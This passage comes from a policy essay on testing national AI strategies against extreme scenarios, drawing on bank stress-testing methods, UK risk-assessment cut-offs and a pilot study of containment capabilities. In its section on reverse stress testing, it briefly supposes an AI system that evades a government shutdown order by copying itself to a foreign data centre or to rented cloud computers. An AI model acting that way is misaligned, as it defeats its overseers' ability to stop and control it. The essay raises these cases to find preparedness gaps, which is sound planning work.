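| Unfamiliar | Millions of AI agents trade mostly with one another, in a currency of their own | Yes, once someone explains how it works |
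| Incoherent | AI does all office work, but no employer uses AI | No |
| Impossible | An AI system guesses every password at the first attempt | Only as a limiting case |

Testing a plan against an imagined world requires working out how the plan would perform there, which people can do as easily for an unlikely world as for a likely one. The world's low probability matters later, when they decide how much to spend. An unfamiliar world takes more explaining, but how unfamiliar it seems depends on the reader and may have nothing to do with how likely it is.

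A stress test gives no usable result if its world contradicts itself. In a world where AI does all office work but no employer uses it, one official can use the first assumption to argue that a retraining scheme is essential, and another can use the second to argue that nobody needs it. The group has to drop one of the assumptions before it can learn anything from the test.

Testing a plan against an impossible AI can still give a definite result. Suppose a plan for protecting the power grid works even against a system that guesses every password, perhaps because operators must turn a physical key. The plan would then also work against any real system that is worse at guessing passwords but otherwise the same. If the plan fails, the planners learn much less, because it might still work against every attack that could really happen. They would have to repeat the test with a weaker attacker.

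This reasoning assumes that a plan does at least as well against a weaker threat, which isn't always true. A slightly less capable system might do less damage each day but go unnoticed for longer.

Planners can also be wrong about what is impossible. The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015) uses "preposterous" for futures that people *judge* to be impossible, and cites Arthur C. Clarke's advice to find the limits of the possible by going beyond them. Planners don't need to follow this advice very far to test an AI strategy. Take-Off may be unlikely, and is unfamiliar to most officials, but to put it in either of the last two rows, critics would have to show that it contradicts itself or breaks a law of nature.

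### Severe but plausible

Bank supervisors have had to decide how extreme a test should be, because they may demand more capital from a bank that fails. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced the rules written after the financial crisis. Its current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026), require scenarios to be "sufficiently severe but plausible". The variables in each scenario must be consistent with one another, and anyone who leaves out an important risk should explain and document the decision.

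The guidelines don't define "plausible". In *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, research at Germany's central bank, Mokinski (2017) takes it to mean having a non-negligible probability. The UK government uses a similar standard for national emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes "reasonable worst-case scenarios", meaning the worst plausible form of each risk. Under both standards, someone still has to decide how improbable a scenario must be to be excluded.

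Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, replace that judgment with a calculation. They describe a scenario by the values of its risk factors, such as economic output and interest rates, and measure how far those values lie from expected conditions. The measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

Maha(*r*) = √[(*r* − μ)ᵀ · Cov⁻¹ · (*r* − μ)].

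Here *r* is the list of values in the scenario and μ is the list of expected values. Cov, the covariance matrix, records how much each factor usually varies and which factors tend to move together. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario.

With two factors, the formula is easier to read. Let *x* and *y* be standardised, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

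Maha = √[(*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²)].

Suppose the factors are unemployment and loan defaults, with a correlation of 0.8. If both rise by two standard deviations, the distance is √(1.6 / 0.36), or about 2.1. If unemployment rises by two and defaults fall by two, the distance is √(14.4 / 0.36), or about 6.3. Each factor moves equally far in both cases, but the second combination is much less plausible because the two usually rise and fall together.

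The bank then sets a maximum distance *k* and searches every scenario within it for the largest expected loss. Raising *k* allows worse but less plausible scenarios. Breuer and colleagues tried this on model portfolios of 100 loans of €10,000 each, some in euros and some in Swiss francs. They compared the worst case with a scenario a bank might pick by hand, a 3 per cent fall in economic output, which has a distance of 5.42. The table gives the expected profit in euros on loans to the riskier borrowers.

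| Loans | Expected conditions | Output falls by 3% | Worst case at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In euros | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| In Swiss francs | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |

A manager who tested the franc loans against the recession would have seen profit fall by about €50 and felt safe. An equally plausible scenario, a sharp rise in the franc, turns the profit into a loss of nearly a tenth of the money lent. The recession is also a much worse test of the franc loans than of the euro loans, so the right stress test depends on what a bank owns.

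A mild test can even point planners to the wrong danger. With a maximum distance of 2, the worst case for the franc loans is a slightly weaker franc, and the portfolio still makes €15,400. With a maximum of 4, the worst case is a stronger franc, and the portfolio loses about €26,000. Borrowers have to repay more in euros when the franc rises, and beyond some point many of them can't. A bank that tested only small movements would have prepared for the franc to fall, when the greater danger was a rise. This example supports the first premise better than the banks' failed tests or COVID-19 do, because it shows a case where planners need severe scenarios and a variety of mild ones isn't enough.

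Shocks can also do more harm together than separately. For the euro loans, with a maximum distance of 6, the fall in output alone accounts for 62 per cent of the worst-case loss and the rise in interest rates alone for 10 per cent. The rest comes from both happening at once. An AI strategy that would survive either a large cyberattack or a breakdown in relations with a major AI company might therefore still fail if the two coincided.

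### Without a history to measure

Breuer and colleagues estimate the distribution of their risk factors from historical data. Transformative AI has no such data, so nobody can calculate the expected values or the covariance matrix.

This matters because different rough guesses give very different answers. Let *x* be how capable AI is in 2030 and *y* how widely organisations use it. A world in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it might lie at (2, −2). Its distance is 6.3 if capability and use have a correlation of 0.8, 2.8 if they are uncorrelated, and 2.1 if their correlation is −0.8. A limit of 4 would exclude this world under the first guess but admit it under the other two.

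A planner could estimate the correlation between AI capability and use from the past few years, when both grew, but couldn't tell from that period's data whether it would hold under a much larger change in capability. Banks have a milder version of this problem. The Basel Committee allows for scenarios that depart from historical events and relationships when new weaknesses appear or the data contain no severe crisis.

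As with robust decision making, the search covers only the factors in the model. A bank that had left the exchange rate out of its model would have learned nothing about the franc, however thorough its search.

Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2020) discuss the reverse problem, in which a planner fixes the size of the loss and looks for the most plausible scenario that causes it. This question is often more natural, because an institution may know how much it can afford to lose. But their method of estimating plausibility still needs a distribution calibrated on historical data.

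### Starting from failure

A planner can work backwards from an outcome without a probability distribution. In a *reverse stress test*, as the Basel Committee defines it, an institution starts from a bad outcome such as insolvency and identifies scenarios that could lead to it. *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015), a rule from the UK's banking regulator, the PRA, requires some financial firms to test their business plans "to failure". Each firm must identify circumstances that would make its plan unviable, assess how likely they are, and address the risk if it is unacceptably high.

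The firm looks for causes of failure first and only then assesses how likely they are. It may well dismiss some of them, but it will know what they are. The method resembles the backwards-logic version of scenario planning, except that it starts from the failure of a particular plan.

For AI, the failure might be that a government orders a dangerous system shut down and it keeps running. Officials can work backwards from that to possible causes. Perhaps the system has copied itself to a foreign data centre, the company disputes the order in court, officials have no list of who rents computing power, or nobody notices the problem for a month. The first may require very capable AI, but the others could happen with an ordinary system and a stubborn company, so someone who finds Take-Off absurd should still want to fix them.

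Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. A government can ask who would detect this today, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need, and the answers don't depend on how likely the model is to escape.

People using the method may not think of the right causes, and officials who designed a plan may be reluctant to describe how it fails. Once the causes are listed, somebody still has to make the hardest judgment and decide which are too unlikely to spend money on. For AI, they will have no track record to guide them.

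### The UK risk assessment's cut-offs

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment applies its likelihood test at the start. Mengesha and colleagues report that it uses a two-year horizon and a minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000, and an official account of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, gives the same figures.

The likelihood floor is low enough that most AI scenarios people seriously discuss are above it. For example, an official who gave Take-Off a 1 per cent chance of starting next year would be rating it a thousand times more likely than the floor requires.

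The two-year horizon excludes far more, but the figure may be out of date. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government would not commit to looking more than five years ahead. In 2026, a five-year horizon would include a Take-Off that begins in 2029. But extending the horizon wouldn't change how the government classifies AI. Mengesha and colleagues say it treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, rather than as a possible cause of an acute emergency.

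Without cut-offs, departments could keep adding risks to a risk register indefinitely, and officials preparing for next winter's floods would have to read about every imaginable disaster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the lack of variety in the scenarios and recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios to assess a wider range. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) now covers pandemics from unknown pathogens, or "disease X", and puts the likelihood of a future pandemic at between 5 and 25 per cent, which it classes as high.

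### Thirteen capabilities in 28 scenarios

Whether preparing for hard worlds also helps in milder ones depends on what the preparation involves. In 2021, a House of Lords committee expected much of it to carry over. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, the committee thought the government should build general resilience instead of trying to forecast and prevent separate risks. Sarma and colleagues similarly expect tools for hard AI scenarios to work in easier ones. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot study that allows a first, rough check of these expectations.

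The paper's scenarios were chosen for variety and fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. Each class has eight combinations of features, which should give 32 scenarios, but the paper uses 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations seem to have no scenario.

They then listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of an action and its target, such as containing a system by cutting off its computing power. For each capability and scenario, a rater asks five questions:

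- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Is there any realistic substitute?
- How effective would it be?
- How much harm would using it do?

Rating everything would require one rater to make 9,100 judgments (65 × 28 × 5). The team had time for only 13 capabilities and rated each at most twice. They assigned the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts, and call the results illustrative.

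Nine of the 13 rated capabilities were useful both in existential scenarios, the most severe of three levels, and in at least one scenario of global catastrophe, the next level down. The other four were useful in existential scenarios but not in global catastrophes. All four are forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, their deployment and infrastructure. A government that buys these four is therefore mostly preparing for existential scenarios.

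The second premise needs more support than this, because a global catastrophe is not a mild world. The team also checked which of their scenarios could occur in each of the Office's five worlds for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two worlds, but only about 14 per cent fitted Slow Burn. Most of the crises that these capabilities are meant for therefore won't happen if progress slows.

On the other hand, the four containment capabilities may be useful more often than the team suggests. The team rates the containment of deployed systems as decisive in 32 per cent of scenarios, or about nine of the 28, but only seven scenarios are existential. If both figures are right, at least two of the nine must be less severe scenarios or cyber scenarios, whose severity the team had not coded. That would make sense, because a government might also want to cut off an ordinary model that criminals are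 using to attack hospitals.

The capabilities that help in the most scenarios are rarely the ones that end a crisis. Getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every ranking rule, but getting institutions to act was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios. A government that judged its preparations by how often they help would put coordination first and might never fund containment.

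Preparation for loss of control may also be close to all-or-nothing. In the worst of those scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, and none of the 12 had a substitute. A government with six of them might do no better in that scenario than one with none, although the six could still help in other crises.

The second premise is therefore true of some preparations and doubtful for others. Naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis should help in almost any of them, and Mengesha and colleagues consider it roughly budget-neutral. They also cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their networks for responding to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 during those crises, although they could have done so earlier. The legal and technical means to cut off computing power are harder to justify by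 their everyday uses, so anyone who wants to fund them has to argue that the worst worlds are likely enough to matter.

The team calls capabilities that help without backfiring "no-regret", but that label can be misleading. The team's ratings include the harm a capability does when a government uses it, but not the cost of keeping it ready in worlds where nobody needs it.

### The price of looking

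Thinking about an extreme world usually takes far fewer resources than preparing for it. A dozen officials can spend a day on a reverse stress test, but more thorough work takes more. The Basel Committee warns that supervisory stress tests can require specialised staff and IT systems, and Mengesha and colleagues ran out of time after covering a fifth of the capabilities in their study.

Suppose an exercise costs *c* and has a probability *q* of revealing a gap that costs *f* to close. Closing the gap prevents a loss of *L* in the extreme world, which has a probability *p*, and is worth *m* on average in other worlds. The exercise is worth its cost if

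*q* × (*pL* + *m* − *f*) > *c*.

Suppose an exercise costs £100,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a gap that costs £1 million to close. Closing the gap would prevent a £1 billion loss in the extreme world. If it has no other benefit, the exercise is worth running only if the extreme world's probability is above 0.2 per cent. If closing the gap is also worth £500,000 in other worlds, that threshold falls to 0.15 per cent. If it is worth more than £2 million there, the exercise pays for itself even if the extreme world is impossible.

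The second and third premises are therefore linked. If the lessons carry over, planners can worry less about probability, since even a fanciful scenario may reveal an ordinary weakness. Otherwise, a scenario that took little effort to imagine can lead to expensive preparations, so somebody has to estimate how likely the extreme world is.

### Where to stop

People can invent endless strange worlds, so it doesn't help much that each one takes little effort to examine. The blog Unenumerated (2009) argues that there are so many unfalsifiable theories about the future that the odds of any given one being true are about zero. It adds that futurists who can't explain why similar predictions failed 30 years earlier deserve to be laughed at.

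That is a fair demand of someone who predicts Take-Off, given that Herbert Simon made a similar prediction in 1965. The argument about odds is weaker, because theories don't all have the same chance of being true. The blog also lists artificial intelligence among its unfalsifiable ideas, but parts of the subject have since become testable. For example, evidence could now disprove a theory that AI systems can't sustain long tasks, or that they soon will. The software tasks that the Government Office for Science cites take 12 hours, up from roughly four minutes two years earlier.

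Planners still need a rule for when to stop adding worlds. One possibility is to stop when several new worlds in a row reveal no new kind of failure. A tenth world adds little if it breaks the plan for the same reason as the first nine, for example because nobody has the legal power to order a shutdown. A group might stop too early if all its members think alike, so it would be sensible to let an outsider propose the last few worlds.

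Another is to fix the features in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues do, so that the list ends once every combination has a scenario. In the pilot, though, scenarios within a class differed about as much as those from different classes, so a team that chose other features might have found different gaps.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

If planners multiply probabilities by losses, one fantastic scenario can outweigh all the others. Suppose Take-Off has a 5 per cent probability and a loss of 100, which adds 5 to the expected loss. Somebody then proposes a world with a one-in-a-billion probability and a loss of a trillion. That world adds 1,000, so the department would spend nearly all its money on it. The proposer can always add another zero to the loss, and nobody can show that the probability is too high by a factor of ten.

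A cut-off is a crude solution to this problem. Under Breuer and colleagues' method, a scenario beyond the maximum distance has no influence, however large the loss. The UK's floor works the same way. The result is arbitrary at the boundary, since a risk of 1 in 90,000 would be included and one of 1 in 110,000 excluded, although nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI that finely. Some arbitrariness is probably worth accepting so that invented numbers don't dominate a budget.

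Planners can also use far-fetched worlds only to look for gaps, and base spending decisions on worlds whose probabilities they can defend. A world with a one-in-a-billion chance might still help them notice that nobody is responsible for dealing with a runaway AI system, but it couldn't justify the budget for solving that problem.

Tiny probabilities can also support opposite policies. If someone invents a world in which a shutdown team saves humanity, someone else can invent one in which a dictator seizes power by using the team's authority to switch off rivals' systems. With equally arbitrary numbers, the two scenarios cancel out. This is a reason to distrust the calculation and a reminder that the power to contain AI has its own risks.

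None of this is a good reason to ignore Take-Off at 5 per cent, or even 1 per cent, since emergency planners ordinarily work with such probabilities. Anyone who dismisses Take-Off as a one-in-a-billion fantasy would need to explain how they can be so certain when experts disagree so widely.

### Credibility and attention

Breuer and colleagues warn that highly implausible scenarios put the credibility of the whole analysis at risk, and ask whether managers should react when one produces an alarming result. They do not test this claim about credibility, but it is easy to believe. An official who has heard a long presentation on machine rebellion may skip a later session on fraud. The confusion over RCP8.5 suggests that audiences may also remember an extreme scenario as a prediction.

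Dator would reply that useful futurists should expect ridicule, but that doesn't help a government whose ministers have stopped listening. It is better to look for the mildest world in which the plan fails in the same way. If planners learn from Take-Off that no agency can order a cloud company to disconnect a customer, they can show the same gap with a less dramatic case, such as a criminal who rents computers to attack a hospital. Some lessons don't carry over to a milder world, so planners still need the extreme one to make the case for expensive containment.

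Mild scenarios can also damage credibility, but only later, if events turn out much worse. The advice that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people presumably seemed sober at the time, but COVID-19 killed far more.

Extreme worlds can also draw attention away from ordinary harms. The American planning scenarios that concentrated on terrorism date from the mid-2000s, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, they still shaped the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. An AI strategy built around Take-Off could similarly neglect fraud, cyberattacks and job losses, although the Office expects that AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

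Defenders of extreme tests can answer that a good one often reveals ordinary problems. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity had made the country more vulnerable, and that health and social care were already running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. A severe enough test of the pandemic plan should have exposed both weaknesses, and fixing them would have helped people even without a pandemic. But officials' time is limited, and they won't necessarily connect an extreme scenario to present problems unless the exercise requires it. A department could reserve, say, one session in five for extreme worlds and require participants to end each one by checking which gaps already exist today.
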